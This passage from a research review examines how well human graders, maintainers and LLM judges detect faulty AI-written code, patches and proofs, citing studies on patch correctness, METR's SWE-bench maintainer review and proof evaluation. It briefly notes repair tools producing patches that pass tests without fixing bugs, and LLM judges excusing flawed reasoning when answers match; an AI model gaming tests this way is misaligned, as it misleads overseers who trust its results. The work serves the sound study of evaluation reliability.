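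An experiment on AI-written code could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would prepare correct and faulty versions of both a common and a rare solution to the same problem, and randomly assign whether graders mark a similar solution first. If unfamiliarity makes graders lenient, they should accept both versions of the rare solution more often when they haven't just marked one like it. If it only makes faults harder to find, acceptance should rise for the faulty version alone. If it makes graders suspicious, acceptance should fall for both.

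## Professional developers judging machine-written patches

Professional developers seldom grade complete programs and more often judge patches to programs that other people wrote. They judged machine-written patches long before language models could write useful ones, because researchers had built repair tools that tried small changes to a faulty program until one passed all its tests. A patch could pass the tests without fixing the bug, so someone still had to decide which patches were real fixes. One of the tools, Kali, just deleted statements that might be causing the bug, and its patches sometimes passed.

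### Tool-makers and an outside panel

The researchers who built a tool usually judged its patches themselves, and they had an obvious reason to be generous. To find out how reliable these verdicts were, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional Java developers to judge 189 patches from eight tools. Tool-makers had already labelled all the patches. The developers had 3.5 years' experience on average, and all but two worked for two large software companies. They saw each patch next to the project developers' own fix and answered whether the two were "semantically equivalent", meaning that they always behave the same way. They could also answer "I don't know".

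For 118 of the 189 patches (62%), all the developers who judged the patch gave the same verdict, and for 187 a majority agreed. The average kappa between pairs was 0.69 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73, far above the 0.2 that Messer and colleagues found for the correctness of student programs. But the developers had an easier task, because they had only one question to answer and were shown a correct fix alongside the patch. Le and colleagues write that five developers judged each patch, but they report only 750 verdicts in total, about four per patch, so some unanimous verdicts may come from fewer than five people.

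The panel's majority verdicts compare with the tool-makers' as follows:

| | Panel: wrong (152 patches) | Panel: correct (35 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-makers: correct | 10 | 33 |
| Tool-makers: wrong | 133 | 2 |
| Tool-makers: unknown | 9 | 0 |

They agreed on 89% of the patches. When they gave opposite verdicts, the tool-makers accepted the patch in 10 cases out of 12. The error rates are a better guide to favouritism than this count, because wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by more than four to one. The tool-makers accepted 6.6% of the wrong patches and rejected 5.7% of the correct ones, which gives a criterion c of about −0.04, almost exactly neutral. These figures pool verdicts on the researchers' own tools with verdicts on rival tools, so generosity to one and severity to the other could have cancelled out.

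When correct patches are rare, even graders with a low false acceptance rate can accept more wrong patches than correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes 1,988 patches that had passed their tests, of which only 83 were correct. Graders with the tool-makers' error rates would accept about 78 of the correct patches and 125 of the wrong ones.

### Was the panel right?

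Le and colleagues used the panel's majority verdict as their gold label. They checked it with two programs that automatically write tests to find inputs on which a patch behaves differently from the developers' fix. The programs found such inputs for 51 patches, all of which the panel had rejected. The tool-makers had accepted one of these patches and been unsure about three. This is good evidence against leniency in a panel that votes and can see a correct fix, though individual members may have done worse.

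The tests were much less useful for confirming the panel's other rejections. Le and colleagues write that the tests caught fewer than a fifth of the wrong patches. That is roughly true of each program alone, but together the programs caught a third. Either the tests missed many faults or the panel was too strict.

Mostly, the tests seem to have been weak. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generated about 4.5 million tests for 638 patches, and these exposed 72% of the 381 patches that people had judged wrong. They also exposed 10 wrong patches among the 257 that tool-makers had accepted. However, six correct patches failed the generated tests, in some cases because a test used an input the program was never meant to handle.

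But Ye and colleagues also found a case where the panel had been too severe. A charting program stores the lowest and highest values in a data series, which could be out of date after someone copied part of the series. The developers' fix resets both values during copying. Three repair tools produced a patch that recalculates them at a different point in the program. The makers of one tool had called this patch correct, the makers of another had called it wrong, and the third group couldn't decide. Le and colleagues' panel rejected it, and so did one of their test-writing programs. After discussing it by email with Ye and colleagues, the second and third groups of makers agreed that it was correct. As with the pupil who answered 25 to the blocks problem, the graders had marked down a right answer because it took an unexpected form. Asking graders whether a patch is equivalent to a reference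 makes this error more likely.

Le and colleagues later wrote to 11 panel members who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to re-examine the patch, without saying that they had been outvoted. Five of the eight who replied switched to the majority's verdict. The request may have hinted that something was wrong, but the changes also suggest that many of the disagreements were slips. One person who didn't switch had apparently accepted a patch because it seemed intended to do the same thing as the developers' patch. It checked a setting meant for single quotes to decide whether to put a backslash before a forward slash, whereas the developers had added a separate setting, so it works only if the two settings always have the same value. This person seems to have given credit for intent, which might also explain the middle category in LMR-BENCH.

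Security patches provide some more evidence against a general tendency to accept code. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which participants identified incorrect patches more easily than correct ones. Kaufman and Murali found the opposite when programmers judged assertions.

### Wrong code that is still useful

Programmers may also knowingly give wrong code a good rating. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, recruited 49 professional programmers and analysed the answers of 46. The programmers saw short Python functions by five early code-writing models, each next to a correct solution. For each pair, they judged whether the two functions did the same thing, then rated how useful the model's version would be as a starting point and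 how much effort it would take to correct.

Of the 213 functions that failed their unit tests, 90 (42%) got an average rating of at least "somewhat useful". Only 2 of the 77 that passed got a lower rating. One function meant to count the even and odd digits in a number failed on negative numbers, which a programmer could fix by adding a call to the absolute-value function. Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with the estimated effort of correction (0.94) than with perceived accuracy (0.87).

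The participants answered the question sensibly, since nearly right code does save work, but their ratings were not judgments of correctness. Treating them as such would give a false acceptance rate of 42% and a c of about −0.9, far more lenient than the −0.33 in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. The 42% is also probably higher than it would be for a random sample, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems where a failing function closely resembled the correct solution.

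### Maintainers asked whether they would merge

Maintainers, who decide which patches an open-source project accepts, are much stricter. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an experiment based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 projects. A model solves a problem if its patch passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since.

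The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They knew that some patches came from people and some from AI, but not which. The patches covered 95 problems. METR sent the maintainers every usable AI patch that had passed the tests and counted nearly all the other AI patches as rejected without a review.

On average, the models' success rate was 34.9 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. But the maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged (added to the program), so a rejection was weak evidence that a patch was unfit to merge.

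METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate / 68%

So a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The human patches had all passed the tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment. The average gap after adjustment was 24.2 points.

The two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If t is the average success rate by the tests and m is the average by the maintainers' verdicts, then

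t − m = 34.9

t − m / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives a t of about 58% and an m of about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after adjustment. METR's headline, that roughly half of these patches would not be merged, falls between the unadjusted rejection rate of 61% and the adjusted one of 42%.

Dividing by 68% corrects for maintainers rejecting some patches that deserve merging, but the result is accurate only if they never accept patches that don't. If they accepted 10% of the undeserving patches, the true rate for the model with a 34% acceptance rate would be (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41%, instead of 50%. Any leniency among the maintainers therefore makes the corrected rates too high.

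The 68% is also rough because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected ones can't have been far from acceptable.

### Why the maintainers said no

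For each rejected patch, the maintainers said whether the main problem was that it didn't work, broke other code or was poorly written, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the rejected patches fell short only on quality. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected by…* quotes METR as calling basic functional errors "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. In those cases, the maintainers rejected patches for faults that the tests had missed.

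Rejections for poor quality are harder to assess. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), an article on a site for software engineering managers, Simon Ritter of the software company Azul argues that whether style is good or bad is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. The results for each project are consistent with that. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the experiment, so it is impossible to tell whether their results reflect the project's standards or the maintainer's own.

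The reviews also differed from normal ones in ways that could have made the verdicts either more lenient or stricter. METR could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to review without the checks. That might have made them less alert to faults. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which they would normally object to. But they could earn a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and a review that lists problems may look more thorough than an approval. Some may have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

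Most importantly, each model had only one attempt. In real projects, a maintainer requests changes, the author makes them, and the maintainer merges the patch a few days later. "Request changes" is therefore much milder than "wrong", and METR does not claim that the models could not satisfy the maintainers.

The maintainers reviewed several attempts at the same problem in separate rounds, so the experiment also gives some evidence on whether having seen a similar solution affects a grader. Acceptance rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points per round, which could easily be chance. But the effect could still be large, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 9.

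### How a strict reviewer can miss faults

METR's result is evidence against the idea that people accept whatever an AI writes. It doesn't show that the maintainers were good at noticing wrong code, because "Would I merge this?" is a stricter question than "Does it work?". A patch has to work and also be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. These extra requirements can hide leniency about correctness. For example, a hypothetical reviewer of 100 patches, 40 of them faulty, might catch half the faulty ones and then reject half the remaining patches for poor quality. That reviewer would reject 60 patches in total despite having failed to notice the faults in 20.

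| | Working patches (60) | Faulty patches (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected for a fault | 0 | 20 |
| Rejected for poor quality | 30 | 10 |
| Accepted | 30 | 10 |

The reviewer accepts 40 of 100 patches, about the same share as METR's maintainers did before adjustment. The reviewer judges that 50% of the faulty patches work, a false acceptance rate as high as that of the graders in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but approves only 25% of the faulty patches for merging, because ten of them also happened to be badly written.

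As a check, METR had real maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. It found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The maintainers therefore seem to have accepted very little failing code, unlike Wen and colleagues' graders. But the sample was small and not random, and a rejection for clumsy style counted the same as one for the fault that made the tests fail.

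Faulty patches do get merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches that coding agents wrote to make programs run more efficiently. Of 30 merged patches the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 had no significant benefit or made performance worse. Many came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the patch achieved anything. The people who merged the nine patches presumably believed a plausible claim without measuring it.

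The same projects merged 41% of the agents' patches and 80% of those written by people, but much of that difference comes from people merging their own work. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' patches and 35% of the human ones, so the figures don't show that reviewers held AI to a higher standard.

Maintainers have good reasons to demand more than a hired grader would. They have to repair whatever breaks later, so a false acceptance makes a lot of work for them, while asking for another revision takes little effort. By the formula for β given earlier, both facts imply a stricter criterion. They also know the rest of the program, which Ritter thinks is how they spot a patch that would break something elsewhere. METR's result is therefore a poor guide to how a researcher will grade with ten minutes per solution, no stake in the code and no author to send it back to.

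### Benchmarks that ask what a maintainer would accept

Some benchmarks now judge patches by whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what a patch must do before they would merge it. A patch that fails any of these requirements, called "blockers", scores zero. Failing other criteria, such as readability, only lowers the score. Tests check some of the criteria and a language model judges others, so the maintainers don't have to grade every patch themselves.

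A patch can work correctly and still be unfit to merge. In one of the tasks, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the place where the function currently sends its output. A user would see the same message either way. But if someone later redirected the function's output, the message would be split between two places, so the patch fails a blocker. Accepting this patch would be a grading error if the grader was asked whether to merge it, but not if the grader was asked only whether it works.

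Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a task describes a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

While preparing the tasks, Cognition also found problems in code that maintainers had already merged. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project accepted, and Cognition writes that its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the accepted code. In one project, an AI agent discovered a security hole. Not all of the differences are necessarily corrections, but a maintainer's approval evidently isn't reliable proof that code is correct. Cognition's criteria may be safer, since the people who wrote them tested them with deliberately wrong solutions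 and checked that a valid alternative would pass. Lu and colleagues report far fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark.

### What engineers say about their own reviews

Outside open-source projects and experiments, most of the evidence comes from asking engineers. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, summarises a LeadDev survey of 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, published in November 2026. About 82% said that developers at their organisation still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

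A reviewer who understands the intent but not the details would probably accept the loss function that divided by β, but this is a guess, because the survey collected self-reports and didn't test anyone. It therefore can't show how much wrong code the respondents accepted, or whether the confident 26% accepted less than the rest. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy among Kaufman and Murali's programmers. Some respondents were also managers, who may not review much code themselves.

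CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if people conclude that human reviewers can't keep up. Respondents may still have answered honestly. The best check would be to count the faults that reviewers let through, but only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that escape into production.

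## Grading proofs, expert questions and long written answers

Someone grading a mathematical proof, a physics derivation or a long written answer usually has to judge it by reading, whereas a developer who doubts a patch can run it. If people accept wrong code mainly because they can't find its faults, these graders should have the same trouble, perhaps more.

Proofs are a good test of graders because mathematicians have strict standards for correctness. A proof can also be wrong even when the statement it tries to prove is true, so a grader can't judge a proof by its conclusion.

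### Students and mathematicians reading the same proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates to judge six short proofs, with no time limit. Three had clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable.

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Undergraduates who accepted it (of 18) |
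|---|---|---|
| Wrong: assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong: muddled algebra | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong: false claim about prime factors | 0 | 8 |
| Debatable: awkwardly written | 7 | 11 |
| Debatable: skips a step | 5 | 4 |
| Debatable: unstated assumptions in calculus | 6 | 11 |

The undergraduates had completed two semesters of courses with proofs, but they accepted the clearly wrong proofs 52% of the time and the debatable ones 48% of the time. Their verdicts were almost useless for telling which proofs were sound.

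The wrong proof that most of them accepted is for the statement that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. Its second line states that n = 3m for some whole number m, which is what it has to prove. Trying out numbers wouldn't expose this mistake, because the statement is true for every n. It would have helped with the proof about prime factors, which is meant to show that any number with a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 9 has a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which has a remainder of 3.

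Both groups spent roughly two minutes on each proof. Eye tracking showed that the students spent 55% of that time on formulas and the mathematicians 45%. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, apparently to work out why one followed from the other. In terms of the fault-search model, the mathematicians' expertise raised the rate at which they found faults without adding time.

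These proofs were easy for professionals, and 36 correct rejections are still consistent with a false acceptance rate of up to about 8%. Graders can also reject a wrong proof without finding its fault. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which six of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof, but only two of them had a legitimate reason.

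### How mathematicians check a step, and what they do when they can't

Weber watched eight mathematicians think aloud as they judged proofs in number theory, which was not their research field. Four proofs supposedly came from students, and up to four harder ones from mathematicians submitting to a journal. In total, the eight read 225 steps that they could reasonably question. They accepted 122 immediately without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6.

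They accepted the other 77 after some thought, but wrote out a proper proof of the step in only 15 cases. In 33 they were satisfied with an informal argument, and in 19 they relied on examples. In six of those 19 cases, a mathematician looked for a counterexample, found none and accepted the step, which is the rule the fault-search model assumes. In another case, a mathematician accepted a claim about 3ᵃ + 1 for every even number a after calculating that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim was true, but similarly simple tests misled many of Wen and colleagues' graders.

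One of the harder proofs had already appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Four of the mathematicians accepted it, and the other four could not confirm one of its steps. Three of these gave no verdict, and the fourth called it "probably valid" but wanted more time. Weber allowed these answers, but a form with only "valid" and "invalid" would have made all four guess based on how far they trusted the supposed author. Trusting the author would have led to the right verdict here, but to false acceptances if the step had been wrong.

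A time limit makes such guesses more common. Five of the eight mathematicians got through only two of the harder proofs in the 45 minutes Weber set aside for those proofs. They would presumably have left more steps unchecked with ten minutes per proof, which is about what the LMR-BENCH graders spent on each solution.

### Disagreements about the standard

One of the student proofs goes straight from "n × n = 3x" to "3 divides n". This follows from the well-known theorem that if a prime number divides a product, it divides one of the factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw the connection, but five eventually rejected the proof, all with reservations. Weber thinks they didn't know whether the student was entitled to use the theorem without mentioning it. Since they understood the argument, more time or skill would not have settled the matter.

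Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found a similar split among 109 mathematicians who judged a single calculus proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians who accepted the proof usually kept to their verdict even when they saw an objection that others had raised, so they seem to have had different standards from those who rejected it. The outvoted developers in Le and colleagues' patch study, by contrast, often changed their minds on a second look, which suggests they had made mistakes.

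The mathematicians who rejected the calculus proof were also more confident than those who accepted it. That makes sense if people reject a proof because they have found something wrong and accept it because they haven't.

Mathematicians disagree more about unusual proofs than about typical ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. They largely agreed about the typical proofs but split over one based on a picture and one that relied on a computer. They regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might disagree with them. This disagreement does not show that an unfamiliar form makes graders lenient.

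In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether a student or a fellow mathematician had supposedly written them.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested people and language models on solutions to mathematics problems that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. They made each flawed solution from a correct one by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, having a model replace the reasoning with a circular argument, or removing a fact from the question so that the solution relied on information not given.

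The 195 human participants were American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three grade-school word problems and graded nine solutions to other problems on a scale from 0 to 3. Three of the nine were correct, three had a wrong answer and wrong reasoning, and three had a right answer but flawed reasoning. Participants first saw six worked examples of grading, and they earned a 10-cent bonus for each item they got right. Only a grade of 3 counted as acceptance, so taking even one point off a flawed solution counted as catching the flaw.

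| | People | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Gave full marks to a correct solution | 83.1% | 90.5–96.6% |
| Gave full marks to a wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 19.7% | 0.1–2.6% |
| Gave full marks to a right answer with flawed reasoning | 25.5% | 16.6–74.8% |

The highest figure in the last row is for o1, an old model. Among the newer models, GPT-5 accepted 48% of the flawed solutions and Claude Fable 5 accepted 17%.

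Sun and colleagues emphasise that people were only 6 points worse at grading flawed solutions than at solving problems, while the gap for most models was far larger. But the gap depends on how well the grader solves problems, so a model that solved every problem and graded exactly as well as these people would have a gap of 25 points. False acceptance rates are a fairer comparison. People accepted flawed solutions less often than most of the models did, but more often than Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. People also had the easier test, because the models' set included competition problems, on which the models did worse.

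The participants' grades would make poor gold labels. They gave less than full marks to 17% of correct solutions to grade-school problems, and full marks to a fifth of the solutions with a wrong answer. Their verdicts on correct solutions and on right answers with flawed reasoning imply a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about −0.15, so the participants distinguished the two fairly well and leaned only slightly towards acceptance.

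Much of the graders' leniency towards flawed solutions involved missing steps, where their accuracy was close to chance. In one problem from the dataset, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. Many people would fill in that step automatically and see nothing wrong. If each type of flaw made up a quarter of the test and people accepted half the solutions with missing steps, they accepted only about 17% of the other flawed solutions. That is no worse than their record on wrong answers, so the apparent effect of a right answer may mostly reflect disagreement about how much working a solution must show.

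A correct final answer clearly influenced the models' verdicts. They often solved the problem themselves, got the same answer, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the reasoning. This reversed between 50% and 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model. A person takes a similar shortcut when they run a program, see the expected output and stop reading the code.

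### Confident wording and long answers

Sun and colleagues told the model that wrote the circular solutions to sound authoritative and use impressive words, so these solutions also test whether confident prose can hide a lack of reasoning. In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that invoked a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to declare that there are 20 trucks.

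Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, objecting that the model credited the solution with an equation it never states. The model's verdict is more defensible than that suggests, because the solution does mention, amid the jargon, that 20 and its double make 60, which is a valid check of the answer. The models generally caught circular arguments more easily than missing steps, and the rough estimate of 17% doesn't suggest that circular arguments were especially likely to fool people.

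Older studies suggest that a familiar layout can make a wrong argument look right. Weber describes a 1989 study by Martin and Harel in which trainee primary teachers accepted flawed proofs in the traditional two-column format and rejected valid ones written as paragraphs. Inglis and Alcock cite research by Healy and Hoyles in which school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks, even when the algebra was nonsense. Nobody had optimised these arguments to persuade, unlike the ones in Wen and colleagues' question-answering test.

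Graders of long answers can still agree well if they have a detailed written standard. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had people and language models judge whether AI systems' responses broke a safety standard. The human raters agreed with each other more than the researchers had expected, while the LLM judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe. As with code, human raters who agree may all be too lenient, but here the researchers attribute the error to the LLM judges.

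### Expert questions and unreliable answer keys

A grader who can't follow an expert's argument may instead compare the final answer with a key, which works only if the key is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions intended to challenge the best models. They found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Anyone who graded those questions by the key would have accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

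Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, required an assumption about the maximum number of cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. Yeadon and colleagues selected questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer, so the 16% error rate may not hold for the whole benchmark.

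Experts found the reasoning much harder to grade than the answers. In a pilot study, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions written by language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the first wrong step only 43% of the time.

The main study had 237 solutions, labelled using the verdicts of physicists and two language models. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of those 24, compared with 26 of the other 213 solutions. Even the gold labels for solutions with right answers but bad reasoning therefore depend heavily on one person's judgement.

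Research problems may have no answer key. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) quote mathematicians who worked with AI systems in 2025. One team reported that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were incorrect, and another mathematician found that GPT-5 skipped details, some of which took days to supply. Models have improved a lot since then, but a grader with ten minutes still can't do days of checking. They can assume the missing details are correct, reject an argument that may be right, or admit that they don't know.

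### What running code adds

Running a program can reveal a fault that the grader would never have found by reading, and the rejection is easier to defend because anyone can repeat the failing test. When a proof is flawed but its theorem is true, testing the theorem cannot reveal the flaw. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) recounts how Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for more than a decade before Heawood refuted it. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Because it is true, nobody could have exposed the mistake by finding a map that needed a fifth colour.

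Expert readers do catch subtle errors without such help. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how Nick Katz, while refereeing Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, asked questions that exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that people are usually not very good at checking the formal correctness of proofs but "quite good at detecting potential weaknesses or flaws". Finding such flaws takes time and knowledge of the field, and few graders of AI output have as much of either as the referees of a famous proof.

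In mathematics, the nearest equivalent to running code is using a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, carefully written checkers make fewer errors than mathematicians. They are also more thorough than unit tests, because a checked proof covers every case. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original.

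Son and colleagues propose an indirect way to check solutions that can't be checked directly. They give a candidate solution to a language model as a worked example and measure how much it helps the model solve related problems with known answers. With one model, this method ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 80% of the time, compared with 71% when the same model was asked to judge the solutions. This evidence doesn't depend on a reader's impression, but it is far weaker than a failing test.

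Code graders have this advantage only if they run the program on inputs that reach the bug, and Wen and colleagues' graders often did not.

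## Grading procedures that change what the grader sees and does

A grading procedure can reduce false acceptances by making the standard clearer, giving graders better evidence or changing what they gain from each verdict. It can also do so just by making graders reject more code, whether correct or not, so a fair test has to count false rejections too.

### Writing down what counts as correct

Sometimes the grading instructions are themselves lenient. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *CoSQA*, asked more than 100 people with programming knowledge whether Python functions answered web search queries. Under their guidelines, a function was wrong if it met half or fewer of the query's demands, so graders could accept one that met most but not all of them. For a query about reading and writing a file, a function that only reads it meets half the demands and is wrong.

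The guidelines also accept functions that do something slightly different from what the query requested. For a query about measuring the distance between two points, they count a function that returns the square of the distance as correct. For the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), that function returns 25 instead of 5. For a query about checking whether something is a list, they accept a function that also returns true for two other kinds of collection, on the grounds that it exceeds the demand.

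These rules suit a search engine, whose users can adapt what they find. But an annotator who followed them perfectly would look very lenient compared with unit tests. At least three people judged each query-function pair. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 after Huang and colleagues dropped pairs with poor agreement, so agreement on the full set was presumably lower.

One remedy is to ask separate questions instead of offering a single scale from wrong to right. Here is how they apply to three solutions, the second of them invented:

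| | Squared distance | Correct output, but uses a library the task forbids | Java method that won't compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give the right output for every input the task allows? | No | Yes | No |
| Would the method work if every step were coded properly? | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Does it do what the instructions ask, in the way they ask? | No | No | Yes |

A benchmark can then calculate its pass rate from the first question alone. Graders may still disagree about whether dividing by β is a flaw in logic or in coding, but this no longer affects the score. Separate questions help when graders see a fault but give credit for intent, though not when they miss the fault.

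A rubric, or marking scheme, written for one problem goes further by listing what a solution to that problem must do. Pathak and colleagues compared such rubrics with general ones that apply to any problem, using language models as graders and human marks as the gold label. On 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems, specific rubrics raised the correlation with the human marks from 0.56 to 0.83. Leniency went from −0.098, which is slightly severe, to almost 0. On the Java exam described earlier, the two kinds of rubric did equally well, possibly because the solutions varied little in approach.

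The rubrics for the algorithm problems list several acceptable methods. To check whether two words are anagrams, for example, a student may count the letters or sort them. The lists could help a grader who has never seen one of these methods, but they don't help with a solution that uses an unlisted method.

More detailed grading can match human marks less closely. The severe automatic grader described earlier, which marked the Java exam one rubric item at a time, had a correlation of only 0.74 with the human marks. Grading with the whole rubric at once gave a correlation of 0.91 and a leniency of only 0.08. Rubrics also take work to write, and every problem needs its own.

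### Running the code on inputs that could break it

People who run code often check only that it runs. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code. Running the code to see whether it produces errors appears in 53% of the accounts, inspecting the output in 23%, and reading the code in 19%. Fewer than 3% mention unit tests. A loss function that wrongly divides by β would pass the most common of these checks.

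Some evaluations now show graders the running program. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users request a program, see two anonymous models' answers and the results of running their code, and vote for the better one. Users can also edit the code and try the program. The researchers argue that people can't judge code reliably without seeing it run, but they kept only votes from conversations in which code had run, so their data can't show how people would have voted from the code alone.

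Zhuo and colleagues did make this comparison for LLM judges. When the judges received outputs such as logs and screenshots, 13 of 15 models agreed with the human votes more often. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 55% to 64%. The other two agreed less often, with one falling from 57% to 47%. The votes record what people preferred, so closer agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean the judges found more faults.

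In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges choose between a correct and a failing solution to each of 310 competition problems. One judge chose correctly 38% of the time from the code alone and 72% of the time with a tool that ran it. The 38% is worse than chance, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the failing solutions and the judge, a related model, favoured their style. On easy problems, where most judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tool reduced accuracy by up to 9%.

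The most useful experiment on people is by Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks. In each task, the researchers had prepared five short functions, four of them faulty, and the programmer had to find the correct one. Everyone could run the code. The conditions differed in what happened first:

| Before choosing a function | Correct choices | Average time |
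|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Say whether each of two machine-written tests is right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supply the right output for each of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. After each answer, the tool removed any function that contradicted it, which usually left three or four. A random guess would then succeed 25–33% of the time instead of 20%, so having fewer functions to choose from explains little of the improvement. But the researchers had picked tests they knew would catch at least one faulty function, so unfiltered tests from a model may help less.

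People were also better at recognising a correct output than at working one out. One task asks for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so for [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. The tool then removed the correct function, so anyone who made this mistake could no longer choose it. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider the option to skip a test essential.

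Their tool ranks tests by how evenly they divide the solutions. If p solutions pass a test and f fail it, then

score = (smaller of p and f) / (larger of p and f)

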